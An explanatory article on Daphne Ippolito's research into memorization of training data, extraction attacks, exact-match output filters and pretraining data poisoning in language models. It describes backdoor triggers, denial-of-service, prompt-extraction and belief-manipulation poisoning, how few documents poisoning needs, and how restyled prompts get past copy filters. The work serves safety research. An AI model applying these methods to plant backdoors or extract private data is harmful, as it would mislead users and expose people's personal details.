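# Daphne Ippolito on memorization, data poisoning and the safety of language models

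## Who is Daphne Ippolito, and what are memorization and poisoning?

Daphne Ippolito is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In particular, she studies how much of its training text a model can later repeat, and how someone can affect a model by tampering with that text.

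The newest account of this work is a short first-person statement on Ippolito's profile page at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds Ippolito through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. The page is undated, but its banner advertises the organisation's 2025 impact report, which suggests that the positions listed on the page are current. Ippolito is an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute and an affiliate of the university's Machine Learning Department and of CyLab, its security and privacy institute. Ippolito is also a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and has worked on PaLM, a large language model from 2022, and Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download. Large teams worked on both, and the computer science bibliography dblp includes Ippolito in the long author list of the 2024 Gemma report.

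Ippolito seems to have become interested in language models before security. Ippolito received a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2022, advised by Chris Callison-Burch of the university and Douglas Eck of Google. MIT's *Daphne Ippolito*, a 2021 biography for a programme for young researchers, lists the student's interests as the properties of large language models, the text they generate and their uses in creative work. Underline's *Daphne E Ippolito*, a profile from the same years on a site for conference recordings, adds decoding strategies (the rules for choosing each next word) and methods of evaluation. Neither mentions privacy. The Schmidt statement lists "privacy and security issues in large language model systems" first, followed by the relationship between training data and what models can do, and ways to make models more usable. The change probably came through a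 project on repeated text in training sets, which both older pages list. The project began as data cleaning and found that models copied out text they had seen too often.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

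p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Developers now run the model over trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and at each point adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. This procedure treats English grammar and one person's phone number the same way, because learning either one improves the predictions.

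A pretrained model continues text but has not been trained to answer questions or refuse harmful requests. Later stages of training, called post-training, turn it into a helpful assistant that does both. Two common methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In SFT, developers continue the next-token training on example answers of the kind they want. In DPO, they give the model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and train it to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen earlier copy of the model. Most models the public uses have been through both pretraining and post-training, so much of the argument in Ippolito's field is about how much of what a model learns in pretraining remains after post-training.

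### Memorization and extraction

Suppose the gardeners of Nether Combe, an invented village, post a notice on their website: "The Nether Combe allotment society meets in the boathouse on second Tuesdays. For the key, ring Ottoline Pask on 01632 960417." A few gardening sites copy it, and all the copies end up in a model's training set. Later, somebody types the notice into the model as far as "For the key, ring", and the model continues with Pask's name and number. General knowledge about villages isn't enough to predict that number. The model has memorized the passage, meaning that training made it give this particular text an unusually high probability, and the person who typed the prompt has extracted it.

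The definition researchers use most is close to this example. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and four colleagues, including Ippolito, call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains s preceded by a k-token prompt p, and the model produces s when given p. They assume greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Their illustration is also a phone number. In their experiments, though, the model had to reproduce the next fifty tokens exactly, about 25 words, so Pask's number alone would have been too short to count.

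A model may have memorized a passage but reproduce it only when given a long prompt, which Carlini and colleagues call the discoverability phenomenon. The researchers took their prompts from the training data, so they measured something closer to the worst case than to an ordinary attack. An outsider who doesn't already have the first half of a text may never extract the second. The test can also count text as memorized when it isn't, because a good model will complete a run of consecutive numbers it has never seen. To account for such completions, the team gave the same prompts to models trained on a different collection of text.

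A stricter idea is counterfactual memorization, which Ippolito helped to develop in a 2021 paper with Chiyuan Zhang as first author. It measures how much difference a passage made by comparing models that had it in their training data with models that did not. This is closer to what most people mean by memorizing, but it requires training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical for large systems.

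All of the tests so far require an exact match. If the model had instead answered "Mrs O. Pask, tel. 01632-960417", they would have missed it, even though it gives the same phone number. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, use "verbatim memorization" for output that exactly matches a stretch of the training set, and "approximate memorization" for output that is recognizably the same text with small changes. When they needed a yes-or-no answer, they counted output as approximately memorized if its BLEU score was above 0.75. BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, scores from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences two texts share. They chose the threshold by looking through examples, and they warn that it probably catches some text that no human judge would call copied and misses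 some that a judge would.

Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared directly. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a model's output was memorized when it wrote without a prompt. They counted a token as memorized if it fell inside a fifty-token run that appears word for word in the training data. Carlini and colleagues instead report the share of chosen training passages that a model can complete, which is usually much larger.

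None of these measures distinguishes harmful memorization from harmless memorization. A model that recites a presidential speech scores the same as one that recites a home address. Lee and colleagues say they treat phone numbers, stock phrases and famous quotations alike, and that much of the memorization they saw looked fairly innocuous.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means placing text in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. For example, an attacker might post a few hundred fake chatbot conversations on a web forum about kettle repair. In each one, the question ends with the meaningless phrase "vellum otter 93" and the reply is a line of random characters. A developer's web crawler then collects these posts along with other pages for training. If the attack works, the trained model answers normally unless a prompt contains "vellum otter 93", in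 which case it produces gibberish.

The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase that sets it off is called a trigger. A backdoor that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but the same method can do more serious harm. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a model that reveals sensitive data when a prompt includes the attacker's phrase. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because testers do not know the trigger.

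Poisoning does not need a trigger. The attacker could fill the forum with conversations in which the chatbot always prefers one brand of kettle to another, hoping the model will repeat the preference to everyone who asks. The main poisoning paper Ippolito co-authored, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), calls this belief manipulation and tests it alongside three kinds of backdoor.

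Their assumptions about the attacker have become a useful reference point. The attacker can insert documents with any content, up to a fixed share of the training tokens called the poisoning rate. At the rate they used most, 0.1%, a training set of one trillion tokens would include one billion tokens of the attacker's text. The attacker does not know the model's design, cannot choose when the poisoned pages appear in training, and has no control over post-training. In most earlier research on poisoned language models, by contrast, the attacker could tamper with the post-training data. That access makes attacks stronger, but developers often check post-training data by hand. Pretraining sets are too large to check this way, and they can include text from sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

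Zhang and colleagues tested whether each attack persisted, meaning that it still had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with a model trained without poisoned data. An attack can meet this modest standard and still fall well short of what the attacker wanted.

Memorization can leak training data and harm someone like Ottoline Pask, whereas poisoning lets an attacker plant something in the model that harms its users. The model learns the allotment notice and the nonsense about otters in the same way, by making the next token more probable, and only the intention of whoever wrote the page differs. One of the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues built combines a planted trigger with a leak, since it makes the model repeat its prompt, including private instructions. That text comes from the conversation rather than the training set, so it is not memorization in the sense used above.

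### What shows Ippolito's own views

Ippolito speaks alone in the Schmidt statement, but only lists interests and positions there, without arguing for a view. There is no known interview, podcast or press quotation in which Ippolito discusses memorization or poisoning. The closest thing to a talk is a set of slides from a 2023 conference on text generation, with eight names on the title slide. In it, Ippolito and colleagues ask whether developers can stop a model from outputting memorized text while it is in use, and answer, "It depends on how we define memorization."

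Ippolito's co-authors have said more than Ippolito has, but their remarks are evidence of their own views. Lee's personal web page, *Katherine Lee*, lists half a dozen talks from 2022 titled "Memorization in Language Models", at Toronto, Cornell and elsewhere. It also lists the 2023 paper on extracting training data from ChatGPT. Ippolito is one of that paper's ten authors, and Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini are joint first authors.

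That leaves the joint papers, where "we" can mean ten people or more. Fortunately two of them say who did what.

The paper on verbatim memorization is the closest to a personal statement by Ippolito. In a footnote, the team explain that they required Ippolito to come first and Carlini last, and ordered everyone between by applying a scrambling function to first names. According to the list of contributions, Ippolito proposed the paper's central filter, which stops a model from copying its training data word for word, "as a solution to memorization". Ippolito also worked on the code and ran the experiments on PaLM and on OpenAI's GPT-3. Carlini identified the filter's weaknesses. Florian Tramèr, of ETH Zurich, thought of getting round such filters by changing the style of the prompt, though Ippolito had earlier written a paper with Emily Reif on restyling text with language models. The paper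 argues that defences of this kind give false comfort. It is fair to read that as Ippolito's considered position, though the argument against the filter began with other people.

Ippolito and Lee contributed equally to the paper on deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training sets, and share first authorship. Lee trained the models. Ippolito ran the search for near-identical documents, prepared the prompts and evaluation data, and played a large part in the planning and writing. Callison-Burch and Eck, the two doctoral advisers, are also authors, credited with mentorship. The 2022 measurement paper lists its six authors alphabetically, which makes it harder to tell who did what.

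Ippolito was an adviser on the poisoning paper. A footnote lists her, Carlini and Tramèr as equal advisers, and Yiming Zhang, of Carnegie Mellon, and Javier Rando, of ETH Zurich, are equal first authors. In computer science, advisers usually help to choose the question and shape the argument, while the first authors do most of the experiments. Ippolito's name on the paper is good evidence that she stands behind its conclusions, but not that any particular claim or phrase in it began with her rather than with Zhang, Rando, Carlini or Tramèr.

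## What do models memorize, and does blocking exact copies protect anyone?

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

A project on repeated text probably led Ippolito towards privacy. C4, a collection of 360 million web documents that developers use for pretraining, contains one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times. Its makers had already removed duplicates with a simple method, and Lee and colleagues wrote two tools to find those it had missed.

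One tool finds exact repeats by joining the whole collection into a single string and sorting all its suffixes (the text from any point to the end) alphabetically. Passages that begin with the same words end up next to each other, so one pass down the list finds every repeated run of fifty or more tokens. The other tool finds documents that are nearly the same, such as flight adverts that differ only in the airports and dates. It collects the five-token sequences in each document and estimates the Jaccard index of two documents' sets, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. About 7% of C4's tokens were in exact repeats, and about 3% of its documents were near-duplicates.

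The team then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version. Each model wrote 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.926% of the tokens written by the model trained on the original C4 were part of a 50-token run copied from the training set. Removing near-duplicates cut this to 0.189%, and removing exact repeats to 0.138%. The cleaned data did not make the models worse at predicting new text. Prompting made copying much more common. Given the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training passage, the model trained on the original C4 wrote a close copy of the rest more than 40% of the time.

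In 2022 Carlini and colleagues measured how copying depends on the model and the prompt. They used GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, trained on a public 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They chose passages so that rare and heavily repeated text, and short and long text, had equal weight, and tested whether each model could complete the last fifty tokens. The share it could complete rose with the logarithm of model size:

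share extractable ≈ a + 0.19 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

Here a is a constant, so a model ten times larger could complete 19 percentage points more of the test passages. The share of passages completed also rose roughly with the logarithms of the prompt's length and the number of times a passage appeared in the Pile. The largest model completed 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt.

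These percentages are far higher than the rate for a typical web page, because the sample deliberately over-represents repeated text. When the team drew passages at random, the largest model completed the end of a 1,000-token passage about 7% of the time. They cautiously estimated that at least 1% of the Pile could be extracted from that model, and concluded that models of this size rarely memorize text that appears only once.

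OPT, a family of models from Meta, showed the same trends but memorized far less. Its 66-billion-parameter version had memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's developers had removed duplicates, but they had also used a somewhat different collection of text, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which explained the gap. They also retested the models from the deduplication project. Removing duplicates had reduced memorization of passages that originally appeared up to about a hundred times, but not of the most repeated ones, probably because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes misses some copies.

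### A filter that blocks exact copies

If cleaning the data leaves some memorized text in the model, a developer might try to block that text from the output. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to withhold any suggestion that matched about 150 characters of public code. GitHub published neither the filter nor the training set, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter filter, called MemFree decoding, and tested it on GPT-Neo. MemFree enforces the exact, or verbatim, definition of memorization.

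Before the model goes into use, the software reads through the training set and stores its n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. The team set n to 10. It keeps them in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that starts as a long row of zeros. Several hash functions each convert an n-gram into a position in the row, and the software writes a one at each of those positions. To look up an n-gram later, it computes the same positions again. If any of them still holds a zero, the n-gram was never stored. If all of them hold ones, it probably was, although other n-grams may have filled those positions by chance. The filter therefore never misses a stored n-gram but occasionally gives a false alarm. To store N n-grams with a false-alarm rate of f, it needs

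m = −N · ln f / (ln 2)²

bits. At the 1% rate the team used, this is just under ten bits per n-gram, however long the n-gram is. They also left out any 10-gram that appeared fewer than ten times in the Pile. The finished filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 for one that held every 10-gram.

While the model writes, MemFree joins each candidate for the next token to the previous nine tokens and checks whether the filter contains that ten-token sequence. If it does, MemFree sets the candidate's probability to zero and the model chooses among the others. This changes only the tokens that would complete a copy, so the user still gets an answer. A cruder system would wait for the complete answer and discard it if it matched.

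If memorization means exact copying, the filter works almost perfectly. It cut the number of test passages that the largest GPT-Neo completed word for word from more than 12,000 out of 30,000 to four. Those four each appeared fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not in the filter.

The invented notice from Nether Combe shows what a filter for exact copies can still let through. It ends "For the key, ring Ottoline Pask on 01632 960417." Suppose, to keep the example short, that the filter stores every run of five words. Someone types "For the key, ring". The model's most likely next word is "Ottoline", but that would complete a stored run, so the filter blocks it and the model uses the second most likely word, "Mrs". It then continues with "Pask on 01632 960417". The filter allows this because each five-word run it checks now includes "Mrs", which is not in the notice. The output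 is "For the key, ring Mrs Pask on 01632 960417", which changes one word of the original and still gives the full phone number.

Real models did much the same. Most fifty-token outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter. In the slides from 2023, Ippolito and colleagues list the usual changes: different capitals, punctuation or spacing, typos, and swaps such as "&" for "and". They call this "cheating", though the model doesn't intend it. The filter removes the most probable token, and the next most probable is often a trivial variant that leads back to the memorized text.

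The filter reduced approximate copying. Average similarity to the original text fell to about 0.6 on the BLEU scale for models of every size, below the 0.75 at which the team counted a passage as approximately memorized. But some outputs were still close copies, many of them lists of numbers. The team also applied the 0.75 threshold to unfiltered output and found up to twice as many memorized passages as the test for exact copies had. Every example they inspected above the threshold was an unmistakable copy.

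An attacker can get around an exact-match filter by changing the style of the prompt. With its filter on, Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake. When the researchers put the Python comment symbol in front of each line of the prompt, Copilot wrote out the whole function in the same format. When they translated the variable names into French, it continued in French. The researchers also gave two versions of GPT-3 the first hundred words of each of 42 open-source licences. The newer version produced a close copy of the continuation for 30 of them. The number fell to 25 when they either doubled every space or put the prompt in lower case, and to 13 when they put it in capitals. An exact-match filter would have missed many of these copies.

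The experiments clearly support the claim that a filter for exact copies does not stop a model from outputting memorized text. The privacy claim in the paper's title is partly an inference. The team tested licences, speeches, song lyrics, novels, code and passages from the Pile, nearly all of it public and much of it copied thousands of times. They did not use a restyled prompt to extract a private person's details. But the mechanism does not depend on the subject of the text, and a phone number can leak past the filter more easily than a speech because it is shorter than the runs of text the filter checks.

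Such a filter also blocks harmless text. In one set of summaries of American laws, 89% of the reference answers contained a 10-gram that MemFree would block, often just the long official name of an Act. Making the filter strict enough to catch short personal details would block even more harmless text. According to the slides, the reason to write a paper about MemFree, even though it is a bad method, was that companies were already using methods like it.

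### Copying in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers were trying to make a model copy, but most users are not. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied how much chatbots copy when people simply ask them to write something. Ippolito is the fifth of six authors. The team gave 3,696 ordinary requests, such as a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on setting up a web server, to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They then searched ten terabytes of web text for any run of at least fifty characters from the answers.

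Between 7% and 15% of the average answer lay inside such a run, depending on the model. Factual writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Real conversations from two public collections showed similar rates.

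Fifty characters is short enough that some of the matches were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", though others were distinctive. The team therefore compared the models with people. On two of three tasks, people's writing overlapped less with the web on average than the models' did, and the typical human text had no fifty-character match. The exception was film reviews, where the human average was above 7%. Of 135 mostly copied reviews that the researchers checked, 122 were plagiarized from other reviews.

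They also asked the models for news articles about real events, some from before the models' training data ended and some from after. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which is good evidence of memorization, but around half of the overlap in those articles would probably have occurred without it.

Telling models not to reproduce existing text reduced copying on average. In Meta's Llama models, overlap fell from about 16% to about 6%. But models given this instruction still occasionally copied 600 or 700 characters in a row. The tested models date from 2024 and developers have since replaced them, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The results support concerns about copyright more than concerns about privacy, since the models mostly copied code, reference text and quotations rather than personal details.

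### What newer experiments change

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured GPT-Neo models that other people had trained, so they could not choose how often each text appeared in the training data. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained their own models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions into some training sets, choosing at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the choice was random, they could tell whether repetition itself caused memorization or whether the repeated texts were just easier to learn.

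Repetition did cause memorization, but the effect depended on the size of the training set. A model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less from the same number of copies than one trained on 100 billion. Larger models still memorized text after fewer copies, as Carlini and colleagues had found. The 2022 prediction that memorization would probably get worse as models grew is therefore incomplete, because developers have also enlarged their training sets, to around 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The Hubble models are too small to show which effect is stronger at that scale.

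Memorization also depended on when the texts appeared in training. When the team inserted them only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no sign of memorizing them. When the team inserted them only in the last quarter, they could extract more than when the texts were spread throughout. They suggest that developers put sensitive data early in training. The evidence for forgetting comes from the 1-billion-parameter models, and the team say their tests give a lower limit on what a model has memorized. A page that stays online and keeps being copied will also appear throughout the training data unless someone sorts the data.

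One of the Hubble experiments supports Ippolito's position more directly than anything in the 2022 paper. The team trained models on many paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies, and could still extract the personal details. When an attacker knew only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases leaked more personal details than the one trained on exact copies, at least for people whose biographies appeared often. The model had learned the facts themselves and could produce them in new words, which leaves little for an exact-match filter to catch.

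Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that some memorization results are inflated, because a good model can complete some predictable passages it has never seen. (A. Feder Cooper worked with Ippolito on the ChatGPT extraction paper.) The researchers want every test repeated on comparable text from outside the training set, with only the results above that baseline counted. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. Given fifty tokens of a passage, the model produced the next ten exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had seen and 1.84% of those it had not. Predictability alone would therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions.

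This barely affects the main extraction results in Ippolito's papers, which use runs of fifty tokens. At that length, Cooper and colleagues found extraction rates of 0.74% for seen passages and 0.04% for the baseline. The baseline figure came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data after all. The rougher check by Carlini and colleagues in 2022, using models not trained on the Pile, supports the same conclusion. GPT-2 completed 6% of the test passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo of similar size. On the random sample, GPT-2 completed 2% of the 1,000-token passages, against 4% for the smallest GPT-Neo and 7% for the largest. The trends remain after this check, but some of the absolute figures are lower.

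The criticism applies more strongly to the 7% to 15% overlap that Aerni and colleagues report. Fifty characters is about 12 to 20 tokens, close to the length at which Cooper and colleagues found many false positives. The comparisons with human writing and with later news events partly answer the criticism, but the overlap figure should not be read as a rate of memorization. MemFree uses 10-grams to decide what to block, not to prove that a model has memorized something, so its false positives block harmless text.

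A baseline matters most for approximate matching, because a looser test counts more lucky guesses as memorization. The newer work supports the older work on this point. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a recent novel by the same author as the baseline. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could extract 12.3% of the book exactly, and at least 18.7% if up to five tokens in each fifty could differ. An exact test would have missed about a third of the extractable text.

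The same experiment distinguishes what a model has memorized from what anyone could extract from it. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. By the exact measure, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a probability above the baseline, but for some of those passages p was around 10⁻²¹. Producing one of them would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Cooper and colleagues would call such a passage memorized but not extractable, and it is hard to see how it could harm anyone's privacy.

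### Is memorization still the main privacy problem?

Niloofar Mireshghallah, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon, thinks the field has spent too long on the wrong threat. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call word-for-word leakage of pretraining data "overrated". Developers now train on huge, varied collections and pass over them only a few times, which reduces the influence of any one text. Exact extraction usually requires a text to have been repeated. According to the summary of The Information Bottleneck's January 2026 podcast episode, *Privacy in the Age of Agents with Niloofar Mireshghallah* (2026), Mireshghallah goes further and says memorization is no longer the problem.

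The summary lists three threats that Mireshghallah considers more serious. A model can infer things nobody told it, such as where someone took a photograph. It can gather scattered public facts about a person. An AI agent with access to private files or messages can pass them on to someone who shouldn't have them. In one of Mireshghallah and Li's examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. People use such names to answer password-recovery questions.

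Mireshghallah and Li also counted 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% were about leakage of training data and 2% were about leakage through agents. These percentages show where researchers have put their effort, but not how much harm each kind of leak causes. Leakage through agents isn't necessarily a bigger threat because it has been studied less.

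In their objection, Mireshghallah and Li partly agree with Ippolito. They list leakage of meaning rather than exact wording among the risks that remain, which is close to the argument of the MemFree paper. They also treat memorization in later training on smaller datasets as a real danger. Mireshghallah co-wrote *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) with Katherine Lee and Florian Tramèr, both regular co-authors of Ippolito's. In it, they argued that the usual technical protections rest on much too narrow an idea of privacy. Ippolito and colleagues cite that paper when they warn that public data can still raise privacy concerns.

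Researchers disagree mainly about how much the remaining leakage matters. Mireshghallah and Li say research has shown that exact copying poses no significant risk, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times, and cite a 2021 paper by Carlini and others. Ippolito and colleagues cite the same paper for nearly the opposite point, that GPT-2 could output people's personal information. The Hubble results give some support to both views. Details that appear once or twice in an enormous training set are probably safe from simple attacks. But in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew most of a person's details to recover the rest almost every time. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

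Ippolito's results don't show which threat is largest. They concern what is stored in a model's parameters, so they don't apply to an agent that forwards a private email or a model that guesses a location from a photograph. They also matter somewhat less when a search tool can find the same fact on the live web for less than a dollar. If Ottoline Pask's number is still on the allotment society's website, an attacker doesn't need to extract it from a model. Memorization is more worrying once the society takes the notice down, because a search tool will eventually stop finding the number, but a model that has memorized it can still output it.

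## Does post-training remove what pretraining put in?

A model that has memorized Ottoline Pask's phone number or has a planted backdoor usually goes through post-training before the public can use it. Post-training is meant to make a model behave well, but SFT and DPO mainly change how it responds to prompts like the ones in their datasets. A developer's example conversations won't contain the trigger phrase "vellum otter 93", so this training doesn't directly make the model less likely to produce gibberish after seeing it.

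Zhang and colleagues, with Ippolito as an adviser, tested this in October 2024. They describe their study as the first to poison pretraining data and then measure what remained after post-training.

### Four attacks on OLMo

The team used the public code for OLMo, an open family of language models, to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model read 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's full training set. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 100 million of those tokens came from the attacker. The researchers trained separate models for each attack, then put them all through SFT and DPO, using conversations chosen to teach helpful answers and safe responses to harmful requests. The poisoned text imitated chatbot conversations but never used the finished models' chat format, since a real attacker would not know it.

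In the denial-of-service attack, a trigger should make the model produce gibberish. To recognise gibberish automatically, the team had another model, Llama 3, compute the perplexity of each answer:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ is the probability that Llama 3 gives to the i-th token. The team counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, meaning the typical token had a probability below 1%. After both stages of post-training, poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their answers had the same perplexity as those of clean models.

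The context extraction attack tries to make the model repeat its prompt. The researchers measured how much of the prompt reappeared in the right order and kept the best of ten attempts. For comparison, they attacked clean models with a handwritten request for the prompt, a method from an earlier paper by Yiming Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito. The larger poisoned models leaked more than clean models did under the handwritten attack, but for the smallest model, the handwritten attack worked better.

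Belief manipulation needs no trigger. The team chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. For the factual comparisons, they always promoted the false answer. They wrote 50 questions about each product pair and each factual comparison, put 40 in the poisoned text and kept 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a question if the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative. Poisoned models favoured the attacker's answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Because the test compares two prepared sentences, it detects a bias but doesn't measure how often a chatbot would express it in conversation.

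Jailbreaking was the only one of the four attacks that failed. It was meant to plant a trigger that would make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When the trigger was present, poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although they often became incoherent.

### Why the jailbreak failed

In their 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues attributed this failure to ordinary safety training, which they wrote "overwrites the backdoor". They withdrew that explanation in the version of the paper published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and reported that the poisoned models could not reliably produce the jailbreaking behaviour even before safety training. To comply with a harmful request, a model must write a coherent answer, and these models had not learned to do so from the small amount of conversation in the poisoned text.

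After this correction, the paper no longer supports the view that post-training removes some behaviours from pretraining but not others. The jailbreak had seemed to be its example of removal, but SFT and DPO had little to remove. In the published experiments, three attacks survived post-training and one never properly worked, so evidence that post-training can remove a backdoor has to come from other work.

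The correction also softens an apparent conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained backdoors into Claude models, including one that inserted security flaws into code, and found that safety training mostly failed to remove them. The preprint presented its jailbreaking result as evidence against this finding. But Hubinger and colleagues had fine-tuned finished models on large amounts of malicious data, so their backdoors were well established before safety training began. Zhang and colleagues' attacker could only scatter text through a pretraining set. The two results can both be right, because *Sleeper Agents* is evidence about whether safety training removes a strong backdoor, while the jailbreaking experiment is mostly evidence about how hard it is for an outsider to create one.

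The 2024 models were also weak. The largest was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter. A common guideline for efficient training, called Chinchilla-optimal, is 20, and developers now often go far beyond that. The largest model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size. The team think a more capable model might learn to jailbreak from enough poisoned text. The team also used only SFT and DPO, whereas developers now often add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task.

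### One token in 100,000

Training models from scratch is expensive, so the team tested lower poisoning rates only for denial of service, their most effective attack. It still clearly persisted at 0.001%. That is one token in 100,000, which in this training set means

100,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000,000 tokens.

The attack worked about as well at a rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%. The lowest rate the team tried was 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, and they do not claim that the attack clearly persisted there. Some retellings wrongly say that this rate, one token in a million, was enough. The team did not test the other attacks at such low rates, so it is unknown whether they would survive.

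Every model in the study was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the training set or a certain amount of text. A share of 0.001% is 1 million tokens in a training set that size and 150 million in one of 15 trillion tokens. If the amount matters rather than the share, 1 million might still be enough for the larger set.

### A fixed number of documents

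Other researchers have since confirmed that poison in pretraining can create these backdoors. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments inside a single training run to save money. In one, they repeated both the context extraction and the denial-of-service attack, using Zhang and colleagues' code to generate the poisoned text. Their main model, from a newer OLMo generation, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens for context extraction and 0.01% for denial of service, and both attacks worked. But they tested the model straight after pretraining, without any safety training, so their replication doesn't show whether the backdoors would survive post-training.

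A month later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to separate the effect of the share of poisoned documents from the effect of their number. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models were trained on more clean text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents for a denial-of-service backdoor into each training set, and trained 72 models in all. Rando and Carlini, who had worked on the 2024 paper, were co-authors, but Ippolito was not.

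The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training set and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training data, the same documents should have become much less effective as the training set grew.

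The older results fit this quite well. In 2024 the attack clearly worked with a million tokens but not with 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough, but 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, were not. The two teams wrote their poisoned text differently and tested at different stages, so the agreement is only rough. Still, both studies suggest this simple attack needs between 100,000 and a million tokens.

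The same pattern appeared when the team poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the extra training that developers give a pretrained model. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed barely changed. They fitted a formula in which that number grows roughly as log log n, where n is the dataset's size, but they warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

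*Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the UK AI Security Institute's short announcement of the work, concludes that poisoning "could be more feasible than previously believed" but does not mention post-training, a serious omission for anyone worried about finished chatbots. The team measured the 250-document result on pretrained models and states in its paper that it did not assess whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, lists surviving post-training among the difficulties an attacker would still face.

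Souly and colleagues ran one small test of removal, on a different backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They added it to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by continuing its pretraining on partly poisoned data. More pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. They then tried a simple imitation of safety training, using 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. They also added the backdoor to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through fine-tuning. In that model, 50 to 100 such examples weakened it considerably but did not eliminate it.

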